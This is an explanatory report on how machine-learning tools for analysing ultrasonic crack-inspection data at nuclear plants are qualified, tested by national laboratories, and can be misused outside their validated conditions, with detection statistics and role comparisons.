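# Improper use of AI inspection tools at nuclear plants, and how regulators can check for it

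## What AI inspection tools do at a nuclear plant and who answers for them

Nuclear power plants regularly examine their pipes, welds and pressure vessels for cracks, mostly with ultrasound. These examinations produce large amounts of data, which some plants have begun to search with machine-learning software, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that derives its rules from examples. Each tool has passed a formal test for particular components, materials, flaw types, probes, settings, software version and human role, and these are its conditions of use. Improper use is any use outside those conditions, whether or not the user knows it. Examples include running a model built for one kind of weld on another kind, and looking only at the places the software has marked when the approved procedure requires a person to look at everything.

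The licensee, the company licensed to run the plant, is responsible for the examination. Examiners, who work for the licensee or its contractor, collect and analyse the data. Industry documents often call them inspectors or analysts. From here on, "inspector" means only a member of the regulator's staff who checks the licensee's work. In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

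### Why plants look for cracks

Some metals slowly develop stress corrosion cracking when they spend years under stress in hot water, which can cause reactor coolant to leak. During the 1980s, this cracking spread through the piping of American boiling water reactors, and inspections at the time often missed it. Carl Latiolais of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, recalls in EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) that regulators nearly forced plants to shut down. "They had lost a lot of trust in NDE," he said, referring to nondestructive examination, the search for flaws in a component without damaging it.

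A second wave of cracking appeared in pressurised water reactors in the 2000s, in a nickel-based metal called Alloy 600. Examinations early in that decade revealed failures in a reactor head penetration at one plant and in a main coolant weld at another. Regulators ordered quicker examinations of such parts, and serious limits in the examination technology soon became apparent.

The new software is also aimed mainly at these two kinds of component. Head penetrations are the 60 to 80 openings in the thick steel lid of a reactor vessel. Tubes pass through them, carrying the equipment that controls the nuclear reaction. A dissimilar metal weld joins two different metals, such as a carbon steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe.

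### How an ultrasonic examination becomes a record

A probe sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal. Any boundary, such as the far wall, the edge of a weld or a crack, reflects part of the sound. An A-scan plots the returning signal against time at one probe position. A-scans taken along a line and set side by side make a B-scan, which resembles a slice through the metal. A C-scan shows the same data from above. When an encoder logs the probe's position throughout, people can study the resulting data file later and software can process it. Manual examination, in which the examiner moves the probe by hand and watches a screen, produces no such file, so it needs a different kind of tool.

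For head penetrations, examiners commonly use time-of-flight diffraction. One element of the probe transmits sound and another receives it. Some of the sound travels straight between them just under the surface (the lateral wave), and the tips of any crack scatter some of the rest. A crack tip therefore shows up in the scan as a small arc, and a crack that opens on the inner surface usually also breaks up the lateral wave.

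The examiner searches the scans for indications, which are signals that may come from a flaw, and decides what caused each one. The shape of the part, the boundary of the weld and harmless leftovers from manufacture also produce signals. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that the scans of one vessel head amount to about four miles of data, of which a real problem might occupy a quarter of an inch. In work for the NRC, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) estimated the reading time at about 90 minutes per penetration. One pass over a head with 78 penetrations would therefore take about 117 hours, and the industry requires an independent second review. Examiners work in shifts around the clock while the plant is shut down for an outage.

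Fatigue is therefore one reason to bring in software, and staffing is another. *Findings of a Literature Survey on Machine Learning for Nondestructive Examination* (Ramuhalli, Sun and colleagues, 2021) listed an expected shortage of qualified examiners as one reason for the industry's interest. Four years later, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) still referred to a "potential shortage". Neither set of slides gives a head count, so it is hard to say how large the shortage might be or when it might start.

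The time saving is better documented. EPRI's technical brief *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022) reported a trial in which its team analysed a full set of head data in 4 hours with the software. The analyst estimated that the same job would have taken nearly three days without it. A plant earns nothing from electricity during an outage, so its operator has a strong commercial motive to use such a tool, and probably a constant temptation to rely on it more than its qualification allows.

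### What the software adds

To train a machine-learning model, people label scans to show where the known flaws are, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Real cracks are scarce, so developers have few real examples to use. For its head-penetration model, EPRI used field data from retired vessels, scans of new vessels before they entered service, and mockups, which are test pieces with deliberate flaws. The developers then created more examples by using a computer to add flaw signals, called virtual flaws, to existing scans. In the recordings available in 2022, every flaw ran along the tube, so the only examples of flaws running around it were virtual, which an examiner could not learn from the tool's output.

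Once trained, a typical model gives each region of a new scan a score that roughly measures how much it resembles the flawed examples. The developers choose a threshold, and the software marks every region that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless signals marked, but the software may then miss a faint crack. EPRI set its model to favour detection, but in field trials it marked only about 3 per cent of the data on average. If a scan differs from anything in the training data, a low score is weak evidence that the metal is sound.

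The software either highlights a short stretch of data without locating the suspicious signal inside it, or draws a box around each indication and lists them all in a table. EPRI prefers boxes, although they require more training data, more careful labelling and a more complex model. It considers highlighting good enough for some components. EPRI used highlighting for head penetrations and is developing boxes for dissimilar metal welds, where the examiner has to compare the same spot across many beam angles.

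Examiners still collect the data according to their procedure, then copy the file to an on-site computer, which EPRI calls the ML box. The box detects a compatible file, processes it in less than a minute and produces a report that opens in an ordinary web browser. No data leave the site. EPRI wrote in 2022 that running the models requires no specific training, but its later guide for utilities (EPRI, 2025) is written for users who have had some. The drawback of this ease of use is that a file in the right format can still come from a weld the model was never meant for, so somebody has to check separately that the model suits the weld.

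Everything described so far is assisted analysis, in which the software marks indications and a qualified examiner decides what each one is. Fully automated analysis, with no human review, would need much more evidence and changes to the rules. Software has for some time helped examiners analyze data from eddy-current testing, an electromagnetic method used on steam generator tubes. Applying machine learning to ultrasonic data, where the signals are harder to interpret, is newer.

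The supplier freezes the model before qualification, so it does not keep learning in service and always produces the same marks from the same data. A retrained model counts as a different tool, but retraining can be easy. In EPRI's 2022 trial, a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering marks, so the team retrained the model on site with three files from the previous outage. The share of data marked fell from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The team checked the new version against benchmark data, and the trial ran in parallel with the official examination, which did not rely on its results. In a qualified examination, the same change would have voided the qualification.

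### Detection, false calls and qualification

Probability of detection is the chance that an examination finds a flaw of a given kind and size. It normally rises with flaw size, so engineers draw it as a curve. A test on known flaws gives a cruder measure, the detection rate, which is the number of flaws found divided by the number present. Luck can strongly affect this rate in a small test. A method that finds 90 per cent of flaws in the long run has about a one in three chance of finding all ten flaws in a ten-flaw test, so a perfect score can't distinguish it from a method that never misses. PNNL concluded that estimating probability of detection for nuclear components is complex and that no single approach suits every case.

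A false call is an unflawed place reported as flawed. False calls waste time and sometimes lead to a needless repair in a radioactive area. In assisted analysis, both the software and the examiner can make false calls, and sources count the software's false calls differently. Elen and colleagues count one whenever the software marks something that is not a flaw. EPRI reviewed the marks from its 2022 trial and attributed only about 13 per cent to model error. More than half came from weld boundaries or mechanical effects, and EPRI judged those marks adequate because a person ought to look at such signals. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a licensee comparing two tools' false-call rates needs to know which one each supplier used.

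Qualification is formal proof that equipment, procedure and people together can do a specified examination. The proof usually comes from a test on pieces with known flaws. In a blind test, the candidates do not know where the flaws are. The result covers only the combination tested, so good separate results for an AI model and an examiner do not show that the two work well together.

In the United States, as Ramuhalli and colleagues explain, the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.55a requires in-service examination of plant components and incorporates by reference Sections III and XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Section XI covers plants in service. Its Appendix VII sets minimum hours of training and experience, and written examinations, for ultrasonic personnel, and the NRC adds further conditions, as EPRI notes. Appendix VIII requires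 performance demonstration, the American form of qualification, which tests whether people, procedures and equipment can find and size flaws in realistic test pieces. Earlier rules instead prescribed how to carry out an examination. ASME published Appendix VIII in 1989, and utilities had until 1997 to comply fully. They chose EPRI to run a single industry-wide programme, which now has more than 700 mockups and has carried out over 20,000 qualifications.

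### Who answers for what

A single examination involves several organisations. The table lists the parties at Ringhals alongside their usual American counterparts. Ringhals is the Swedish plant where this kind of software was first used in a qualified ultrasonic examination. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a notice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), names the Swedish contractor, suppliers and qualification body.

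| Party | Its part in the examination | At Ringhals | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | Decides to use the tool, oversees the work, answers for the result | Vattenfall | The utility that runs the plant |
| Contractor | Supplies examiners, collects and analyses data | Wesdyne | An inspection vendor |
| Software supplier | Trains and freezes the model, documents its limits | Trueflaw and EPRI | Trueflaw and EPRI, among others |
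| Qualification body | Tests tool, procedure and people | Swedish Qualification Centre | EPRI's performance demonstration programme |
| Regulator | Sets rules, reviews requests, inspects | Swedish Radiation Safety Authority | NRC headquarters and regional offices |

A licensee can contract out all of this work but remains responsible for it. If a contractor's examiner runs the wrong version of a model, the regulator will take the matter up with the licensee. Yet the licensee is poorly placed to know the model's limits by itself. The supplier knows which flaws and materials were in the training data, and the contractor knows which settings its examiners used. Much improper use could arise unintentionally because these parties don't share what they know.

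In the United States, EPRI helped to develop the leading tool for head penetrations and also runs the programme that would test a procedure built around that tool. At Ringhals, a separate Swedish body issued the qualification, though it used mockups supplied by EPRI. EPRI's two roles in the United States give the NRC a reason to look at how it keeps them apart, although the overlap is not evidence that the test is lax.

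Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices visit plants, often during an outage, to check what the licensee and its contractor did, but they do not repeat the examination. At headquarters, specialists in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation review technical questions, such as a licensee's request to depart from the ASME Code. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research pays for independent studies, including those by Ramuhalli and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Regional inspectors will rarely be experts in machine learning, so headquarters has to supply most of the questions they ask on site.

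Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence (SI)", so searches of its documents may need both terms. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that they refer to the same technologies.

### How far use has gone by late 2026

The main distinction is whether an examination is credited, meaning the licensee relies on it to meet a legal requirement. Credited use requires qualification. Vattenfall began credited use at Ringhals in June 2025, after Sweden's qualification body had qualified the software for head penetrations. It used the tool in two consecutive outages, and the qualification now covers reactors 3 and 4.

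American plants have been more cautious. In August 2026 EPRI Journal reported that the software was supporting oversight at three of them and that NRC staff had watched the work in the field. In this role, the licensee uses the software to check its contractor's results, while the credited analysis proceeds as usual. According to EPRI's 2025 guide, this backup use needs no qualification. EPRI also used the guide to invite vendors to start developing AI-assisted procedures for qualification under the ASME Code, and Elen and colleagues judged that tools for head penetrations were close to being able to pass. Even so, NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists a January 2026 meeting with industry, and the documents for it included a presentation on the "development" of an AI qualification protocol. The public record so far contains no sign that a US licensee has taken credit for an AI-assisted examination,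 but this is weak evidence that none has, since a contractor could qualify a procedure without announcing it.

EPRI is also working on tools for dissimilar metal welds, the core shroud and core barrel (steel cylinders around the fuel), manual ultrasonic examination, and video from visual examinations inside the reactor. Most of what is publicly known about the use of AI inspection tools in the field comes from EPRI, which has an interest in their success.

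Plants also use AI for many tasks other than finding cracks. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) counts hundreds of uses across all plant departments, many of them outside NRC requirements. Slider and Voelsing, speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, expected image and pattern recognition to reach the regulator before generative AI. The most prominent language-model product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. One of its assistants uses regulatory and industry documents to answer plain-language questions, and another searches reports of past operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). An engineer who trusts a wrong answer from NIVA could make a bad decision about an examination.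 But NIVA does not analyse ultrasonic scans, and the following sections mainly cover problems with software that does.

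## Finding out what the tool can and cannot detect

To learn what a flaw-finding tool misses, testers have to run it on metal with known flaws, then change the metal, the flaws or the probe and see when the results get worse. Two national laboratories have done this for the NRC, and Elen and colleagues presented both sets of results in June 2025. PNNL tested a commercial product, while Oak Ridge trained its own small networks to find out what makes them fail. Both tests were small, but neither laboratory sells the software, so their figures are a good starting point for a licensee or regulator.

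### How PNNL tested a commercial tool

PNNL tested Box, a product made by Trueflaw, one of the software suppliers at Ringhals. Like EPRI's ML box, it takes a scan file and returns a web page listing the places it has marked. The model PNNL tested, which it received in April 2025, is for dissimilar metal welds. Ringhals uses a different model, for head penetrations, so the results below don't apply to that plant.

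PNNL's staff scanned mockups of welds between a pipe and a nozzle. Most had an outside diameter of 12 to 14 inches, and one measured 36 inches. Two had a full structural overlay, a thick layer of weld metal that plants add over an old joint to strengthen it. Most of the mockups contained flaws around the pipe's circumference. The flaws were mainly thermal fatigue cracks, which manufacturers grow by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal, with a few machined notches. The staff scanned each weld from both sides.

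The test data came from the same procedure as Box's training data, so the conditions were favourable for Box. The flaws that PNNL describes do not include stress corrosion cracks, the main worry in these welds. Such cracks often branch, and a model may not find them as readily as thermal fatigue cracks.

A Level III examiner, who holds the highest grade of certification, compared every mark with the known flaws, using four rules:

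- A mark on a real flaw was a detection, but each flaw could supply only one.
- Any further mark on the same flaw was a reject, as was a mark with zero size in every direction.
- A mark on sound metal was a false call. This category included some marks of 2 mm or less that looked like flaws.
- A flaw with no mark was a miss.

In one example, Box made six marks on a scan containing two flaws. The examiner counted two marks as detections and rejected the other four, three because they repeated a flaw already found and one because it had no size. None of the rejected marks counted as a false call, but an examiner at a plant would still have had to review them. The false-call figures therefore understate how much reviewing Box creates.

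PNNL could not automatically score the positions of Box's marks because the output gave limited information about location. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the mark and the flaw by the total area they cover together. Without this measure, the examiner had to judge whether a mark belonged to a flaw. Since Box made many marks, a few could have landed near a flaw by chance.

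### What the scores mean

Box missed three flaws and had a detection rate of 92.5 per cent, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Machine-learning researchers also use other measures, some of which have names that are misleading in this context.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | Flaws found ÷ all flaws | 92.5%, or 0.93 |
| Precision | Detections ÷ (detections + false calls) | 0.44 |
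| Accuracy | Detections ÷ (detections + false calls + misses) | 0.42 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.60 |
| False call probability | Denominator not given | 44% |

The 95 per cent bounds on the detection rate were about 81 and 99 per cent, so even on mockups like these, Box might miss anywhere from one flaw in a hundred to almost one in five in the long run. Elen and colleagues do not describe the three missed flaws. Three shallow flaws would suggest a size limit, and three flaws under overlays would suggest that the model can't handle overlays. They also do not say whether a flaw scanned from both sides counted once or twice. If it counted twice, the test contained fewer than 40 separate flaws.

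A precision of 0.44 with 37 detections implies about 47 false calls, so more than half of the marks that the examiner did not reject were wrong. Precision depends heavily on how many flaws the test pieces contain. Plant welds have far fewer flaws than mockups, so nearly all of Box's marks at a plant would be false calls, even if it marked sound metal no more often there.

The false call probability of 44 per cent is harder to interpret. Engineers normally divide the unflawed metal into sections and calculate the share that have a false call, but Elen and colleagues don't give the number of sections or any other denominator. The figure equals the tool's precision, which could be a coincidence or a mistake. It can't be the share of marks that were wrong, because that is one minus precision, or 56 per cent. Until PNNL publishes the denominator, a licensee should not compare this 44 per cent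 with another tool's false-call rate.

The accuracy of 0.42 is so low only because PNNL appears to have left out true negatives, the unflawed places that a tool correctly leaves unmarked. Accuracy normally includes them, but Box marks whatever it finds in a continuous scan, so there is no natural number of unmarked places to count. The published value fits the formula in the table. Oak Ridge's networks sorted separate images, so its accuracy figures include true negatives and can't be compared with PNNL's.

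### What a newer model changed

Trueflaw then sent PNNL an updated weld model, which found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen and colleagues date its arrival to June 2025, while Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* gives July. Neither account includes the number of false calls the updated model made.

The difference between the two versions is only three flaws, which is too few to show that the newer model is better. If the test again contained 40 flaws, a tool that misses 7 per cent of such flaws in the long run would find all of them about one time in twenty. The same pattern would also appear if Trueflaw had kept the old model and lowered the threshold for making a mark. To rule that out, PNNL would have to compare the two versions at the same false-call rate. It would also help to know whether Trueflaw had learned which flaws the first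 version missed, since a supplier can tune a model to a set of mockups without making it better at anything else.

A detection rate measured on one version may not hold for the other, even though both run on Box and have the same product name, so the tool may need to be requalified after an update.

### Why the missing cast stainless steel matters

PNNL also had scans of cast austenitic stainless steel but excluded them from the results because no applicable procedure existed. This material has large, irregular grains that scatter and weaken sound. PNNL's *Evaluation of Commercial Advanced NDE* (2025) summarises a comparison of ultrasonic methods in which detection rates fell as the metal's structure became more complex. Rates were lowest for mockups with cast steel on both sides of the weld. The comparison did not use machine learning, so the difficulty comes from the metal's effect on the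 sound, before any software processes it.

The exclusion was reasonable, because scoring Box on scans with no applicable procedure would have mixed up the limits of the model with the limits of the examination. But the 92.5 per cent figure therefore applies only to dissimilar metal welds without cast steel, and people who quote it are likely to leave out "without cast steel". Some plants have cast stainless steel next to these welds. PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026) reports that modern methods can now reliably inspect this once "uninspectable" material. As such examinations become more common, there will be more cast steel scans that someone could run through a tool with no published results for that material.

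The software may give no warning when this happens. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) point out in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* that a network will return a result for any input. In a laboratory, somebody can compare that result with the known flaws, but at a plant nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

### How a network that found nothing scored 73 per cent

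Oak Ridge's experiments show that a model can fail badly on unfamiliar data. The researchers cut ultrasonic scans into B-scan images, each showing a slice through the metal, and labelled each one "flaw" or "non-flaw". They trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, on images from one specimen and tested it on others.

Specimen A was a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 101 mm long and reaching 30 per cent of the way through the metal. Specimen C was a section of stainless steel pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks. After training on A, the network labelled all 480 images from C "non-flaw", although 128 of them showed a flaw.

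It had therefore missed all 128 flawed images but labelled all 352 unflawed images correctly, so its accuracy was 352 ÷ 480, or 73 per cent. A program that labelled every image "non-flaw" without examining it would have scored the same. On one of the dissimilar metal welds in the 2023 report, the network's accuracy was 85 per cent, although it detected only 7 per cent of the flawed images. Labelling every image "non-flaw" would have scored slightly better, because 712 of the 804 images from that weld were unflawed.

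Most of the metal in a plant is sound, so accuracy is a more misleading measure there than in a laboratory. If one image in a thousand shows a flaw, a tool that never marks any image as flawed is 99.9 per cent accurate. A supplier that gives only an accuracy figure has therefore told the licensee almost nothing about how many cracks the tool misses. The licensee needs at least the true positive rate, which is the share of flawed images that the tool marks as flawed, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unflawed images that it marks as flawed.

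Even the true positive rate needs careful interpretation, because Oak Ridge counted images while PNNL counted flaws. The 128 flawed images all came from three cracks, so they are much weaker evidence than 128 separate flaws would be. Counting images can also understate how well a tool finds flaws. In another test on specimen C, the network marked 16, 54 and 49 per cent of the images of the three cracks. An examiner who followed up each mark would have had a chance to find all three cracks, and the detection rate might have been 100 per cent under PNNL's rules.

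### Which changes made the network fail

The network trained on the same plate did well on specimen D, a whole stainless steel pipe with four saw cuts and three thermal fatigue cracks. In the 2025 results, it marked 262 of the 270 flawed images from D and none of the 327 unflawed ones. So a network trained on saw cuts in a plate can still find cracks in a pipe.

The 2023 report helps explain the difference because Sun and colleagues changed the conditions one or two at a time. In every row below, the network had been trained on plate A with a shear-wave probe and a 45-degree beam angle.

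| Test specimen | Main difference from the training data | Flawed images marked | Unflawed images marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate B | Thinner plate, similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Pipe D | Pipe, smaller saw cuts, some cracks | 89% | 14% |
| Pipe section C | Cracks on the far side of the weld | 31% | 8% |
| Plate B | Images not cropped | 0% | 0% |
| Plate A | 60-degree beam | 0% | 0% |
| Plate A | Longitudinal-wave probe | 35% | 0% |
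| Plate B | Longitudinal-wave probe | 0% | 0% |
| Weld E | Dissimilar metal weld | 7% | 2% |
| Weld F | Dissimilar metal weld | 2% | 0% |

On specimen C, the network marked 31 per cent of the flawed images when the probe and image preparation matched the training data. It marked none when the researchers either left the images uncropped or used the longitudinal-wave probe. Elen and colleagues do not state which mismatch caused the zero detection rate in their presentation, but the pipe section alone probably does not explain it.

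The network did much worse on C than on D even with everything else matched, and Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. The cracks in C were on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld and back, and they were relatively small. The first reason is more convincing, because the network did worst on the largest of the three cracks, which was 70 mm long and went almost two-thirds of the way through the wall. The network did do poorly on small flaws elsewhere, though. On pipe D, the shallowest saw cut had the lowest rate of the seven flaws, and on plate B, a cut inside the weld had a much lower rate than the other three.

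The choice of probe matters because shear waves and longitudinal waves produce different images. The metal moves across the direction of travel in a shear wave and along it in a longitudinal wave. The two travel at different speeds, and part of a longitudinal wave turns into a shear wave when it strikes a boundary, which adds echoes to the image. A small change in beam angle had an equally large effect. When Sun and colleagues changed the angle from 45 to 60 degrees, the network found none of the saw cuts in the same plate it had trained on.

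Image preparation is easier to overlook. Before training, the researchers cropped away surface noise and repeated echoes, and adjusted every image to the same gain, or amplification. When they skipped the gain adjustment on the test images from plate B, the share of flawed images that the model marked fell from 83 to 28 per cent. At a plant, a change in the export settings or file-writing software could conceivably have the same effect, even if the examiner scanned the weld correctly. A licensee therefore needs to control the steps between the scanner and the model as tightly as the model itself.

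In most of these failures, the network marked no images, flawed or unflawed, so its output would have looked the same as for a sound weld. Some other mismatches caused false alarms instead. A network trained on the cracks in C marked 99 per cent of the unflawed images from plate B, which any user would notice.

In 2022, EPRI reported a case where unfamiliar data had a milder effect on its head-penetration model. The data came from an American plant where examiners had missed or misjudged inner-surface flaws in several successive examinations. Most of the files used an inspection setup that was under-represented in the model's training data. The model marked 13 per cent of the data, more than usual for field data, but it marked all the flawed regions every time. This suggests that an unusually high share of marked data is a useful warning that the data is unfamiliar. An unusually low share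 is harder to recognise, since the same model marked less than 1 per cent of the data from a new vessel head.

The Oak Ridge networks were trained on far less data than a commercial product, so the percentages in the table do not predict how Box would perform. Sun and colleagues say their results need confirmation with more data. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) had more success in moving between specimens. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, they trained models on about 500 samples from one weld specimen and tested them on three others. They report good performance, but limit that finding to a given inspection procedure. Together, the two studies suggest that changing the probe or angle is much riskier than changing the specimen, which is often manageable.

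### What more training data can and cannot fix

Doubling the training set with similar data made Oak Ridge's network report flaws much more often, but did not make it much better at distinguishing flawed images from unflawed ones. Sun and colleagues added data from plate B, whose saw cuts closely resembled those in plate A. On specimen C, the share of flawed images marked as flawed rose from 31 to 95 per cent, but the share of unflawed images marked as flawed also rose, from 8 to 50 per cent.

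Varying the training data helped more. A network trained only on the cracks in C wrongly marked 67 per cent of the unflawed images from plate A as flawed. After the researchers retrained it with the saw cuts from D, that figure fell to 9 per cent, while the detection rate stayed at almost 90 per cent.

When the real images vary too little, developers can add altered copies of them, which is called data augmentation. Researchers at Oak Ridge shifted images sideways, changed their gain, added two kinds of noise and applied filters. They measured the effect by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a flaw gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the anomaly detectors they tested, AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 before augmentation and from 0.97 to 0.999 afterwards.

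The gain was large, and the worst cases improved most. It probably came from making the models less sensitive to the kinds of variation that the researchers had added. But a model cannot learn how a branching crack reflects sound from shifted or noisy copies of a saw cut's signal. Virtual flaws go further than such copies, but the added signal still has to come from a real flaw or a simulation. Sun and colleagues reviewed about 135 articles and could not tell whether augmentation had added information or only more signals.

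The older software for eddy-current data has a related weakness. An NRC report on a widely used commercial program warned that relying on it instead of human inspectors could make new kinds of degradation harder to detect. A flaw type that has never occurred in the industry can't be in any training data. Testing on known flaws can't reveal this limit, so the user has to assume that it exists.

Mistakes in the training data also make a tool less accurate. In Oak Ridge's scans, small errors in the starting position mislabelled images near the ends of flaws. Preliminary analysis indicated that such mislabelling could reduce accuracy by 20 per cent or more.

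A careless choice of test data can hide all these weaknesses. When Sun and colleagues trained a network on the three cracks in pipe D, it marked 92 per cent of the images of saw cuts in the same pipe, but between 0 and 20 per cent on the other three specimens. It had probably learned features of that pipe. A licensee should ask whether any test piece also supplied training data, and be suspicious of a high score if it did.

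### Choosing where to set the threshold

Even with a well-trained model, a lower threshold for reporting flaws means fewer missed flaws but more false calls. Engineers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold to make a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds, but a plant uses the tool at only one, so the licensee needs the two rates at that threshold.

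Two of Oak Ridge's results on specimen D give a rough idea of the trade-off in detecting a little more. The results come from two different models, not from one model at two settings.

| Model | Flawed images missed | True positive rate | Unflawed images marked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 8 of 270 | 0.97 | 0 of 327 | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 1 of 269 | 0.99 | 183 of 327 | 56% |

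The classifier sorts images into "flaw" and "non-flaw". An anomaly detector usually learns what one class of data looks like and marks anything that differs from it. In this test, the anomaly detector caught seven more flawed images than the classifier but wrongly marked 183 more unflawed ones, or about 26 extra false alarms for each additional flawed image caught. Its accuracy was 69 per cent, lower than that of the network that found nothing in specimen C.

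Whether the gain justifies the eight missed images depends on which images they were. If they came from the ends of several flaws, the classifier would still have led the examiner to every flaw. But the smallest crack in D was only about 11 mm long and probably supplied about ten images, so the eight misses could also be most of the images of that one crack. The summary figures don't show which images were missed, so a licensee should ask for the results for each flaw, along with its size and position.

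The right threshold also depends on how examiners use the software's marks. If an examiner will look only at the marked places, they won't see any flaw the software misses, so it makes sense to tolerate many false calls. But an examiner who has to dismiss 183 harmless images may start dismissing them too quickly. Sun and colleagues expect that an assisting tool will have to detect all flaws while keeping the number of extra marks reasonable. They don't say how many would be reasonable, and testing the software alone can't determine that.

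### The limits a user must be able to state

PNNL and Oak Ridge have continued this work. The NRC's list of documents for its January 2026 meeting with industry includes "Evaluation of Commercially Available Assisted Data Analysis for Inservice Inspections" and "Evaluation of Machine Learning (ML) for Automated Ultrasonic NDE Data Analysis". A licensee considering Box should get both from the NRC, since they may well supersede the 2025 figures. In June 2026, PNNL was still evaluating an AI screening tool.

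Each model needs its own statement of limits because other models will have different weak points. Seuaciuc-Osorio (2025), in *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis*, rated detection by EPRI's first core shroud model as good but wanted it to better distinguish small flaws from signals caused by the shape of the part. EPRI had not yet quantified how well the model measured flaw length.

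The table lists what such a statement should contain and gives the entries for Box's weld model, based on PNNL's 2025 results. Where those results don't include an item, the licensee has to get it from the supplier or by testing. Without that information, the licensee has no basis for saying that a particular weld falls within the tool's limits.

| The user must be able to state | What PNNL's 2025 results supply for Box |
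|---|---|
| Which components and sizes the test covered | Pipe-to-nozzle dissimilar metal welds, mostly 12 to 14 inches in diameter |
| Which materials it left out | Cast stainless steel |
| Which flaw types and directions it covered | Mainly thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, plus a few notches |
| The smallest flaw the tool finds dependably, and where in the weld | No figure |
| Whether it works when the probe can reach only one side | Scans from both sides, but no separate results |
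| Which probes, angles and scanning procedure it needs | The procedure used for the training data |
| How the data file must be prepared | No details |
| Which model version and threshold the figures describe | Models from April and summer 2025, with no thresholds |
| The detection rate and its uncertainty | April model: 92.5%, with bounds of about 81% and 99%. Summer model: every flaw found, no bounds given |
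| The number of false calls and the counting rule | April model: about 47, not counting repeated marks. Summer model: more |
| What the output does not establish | PNNL did not score flaw size or exact position |

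## Choosing the tool's role, and what happens when the role changes in practice

The number of flaws a plant finds depends on the software's detection rate and on how much of the data an examiner still looks at. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), a recommended practice from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), distinguishes four roles for a tool.

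| Role | What the examiner looks at | What it saves | Main risk | What to prove first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Everything, before seeing the tool's output | The cost of another full human review | The output reaches the examiner early and influences the result | That the two analyses stay separate |
| Marker | Everything, with suspicious areas highlighted | Some effort, but little reading time | The examiner skims the unmarked areas | That examiner and tool perform well together |
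| Filter | Only the marked areas | Most of the reading time | Nobody sees a flaw that the tool missed | That the tool marks every flaw it is meant to find |
| Sole analyst | Nothing | All the reading time | Nobody corrects misses or false calls | That the tool can detect, locate, identify and size flaws |

ENIQ and EPRI disagree about whether a second reader needs qualification. EPRI exempts a utility's checks on its contractor because the credited analysis goes ahead as usual. ENIQ considers that argument but concludes that every role needs qualification, since people who know what the software found may change their own analysis. EPRI's position is reasonable if the two analyses are separate. In its 2022 trial, EPRI's analysts communicated with the plant's inspection contractor only through the utility's staff, so a bad tool could not have led the contractor to overlook a flaw.

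Another use that EPRI lists as needing no qualification looks riskier. Just before starting work, examiners would run the tool on data from the previous outage to learn what the component looks like. They would then begin the credited examination knowing which places the tool had marked in that data.

Plants have already used older, rule-based software alone to analyze eddy-current data from steam generators. The NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* describes tests of one such program on a mockup. The program detected flaws at least as well as human analysts if its users accepted more false calls. The study still advised keeping some human analysis, especially where software replaces both of the usual analysts.

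### The same tool and examiner can find 99 or 83 per cent of flaws

Suppose a tool finds 92.5 per cent of flaws and an examiner finds 90 per cent. The tool's figure is PNNL's result for Box. The examiner's figure is close to one reported for human inspection in an Operations Engineer magazine article on a UK regulatory trial. The figures come from different settings, so the following arithmetic is only an illustration.

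If the tool and the examiner work independently and the plant follows up whatever either of them reports, it misses a flaw only when both miss it. The examiner misses 10 per cent of flaws and the tool misses 7.5 per cent of those, so together they miss 0.75 per cent of all flaws and find 99.25 per cent. But if the examiner sees only what the tool has marked, a flaw is found only when both detect it. They then find 92.5 per cent of 90 per cent, or 83.25 per cent of all flaws, which is less than the 90 per cent the examiner would find alone.

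A simple formula also covers the marker role:

detection = t × a + (1 − t) × u

Here t is the tool's detection rate, a is the chance that the examiner accepts a flaw the tool has marked, and u is the chance that the examiner finds a flaw the tool has not marked. If the examiner reads everything carefully, u is 0.9. Detection is then 90 per cent if the marks make no difference (a = 0.9) and 99.25 per cent if the examiner accepts every marked flaw (a = 1). If the examiner ignores the unmarked areas, u is zero.

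As sole analyst, the tool would find 92.5 per cent, more than it finds as a filter, because an examiner reviewing the filter's marks can reject a correct one but can't add one the tool missed. Without the examiner, though, nobody dismisses the false calls, which made up more than half of Box's scored marks.

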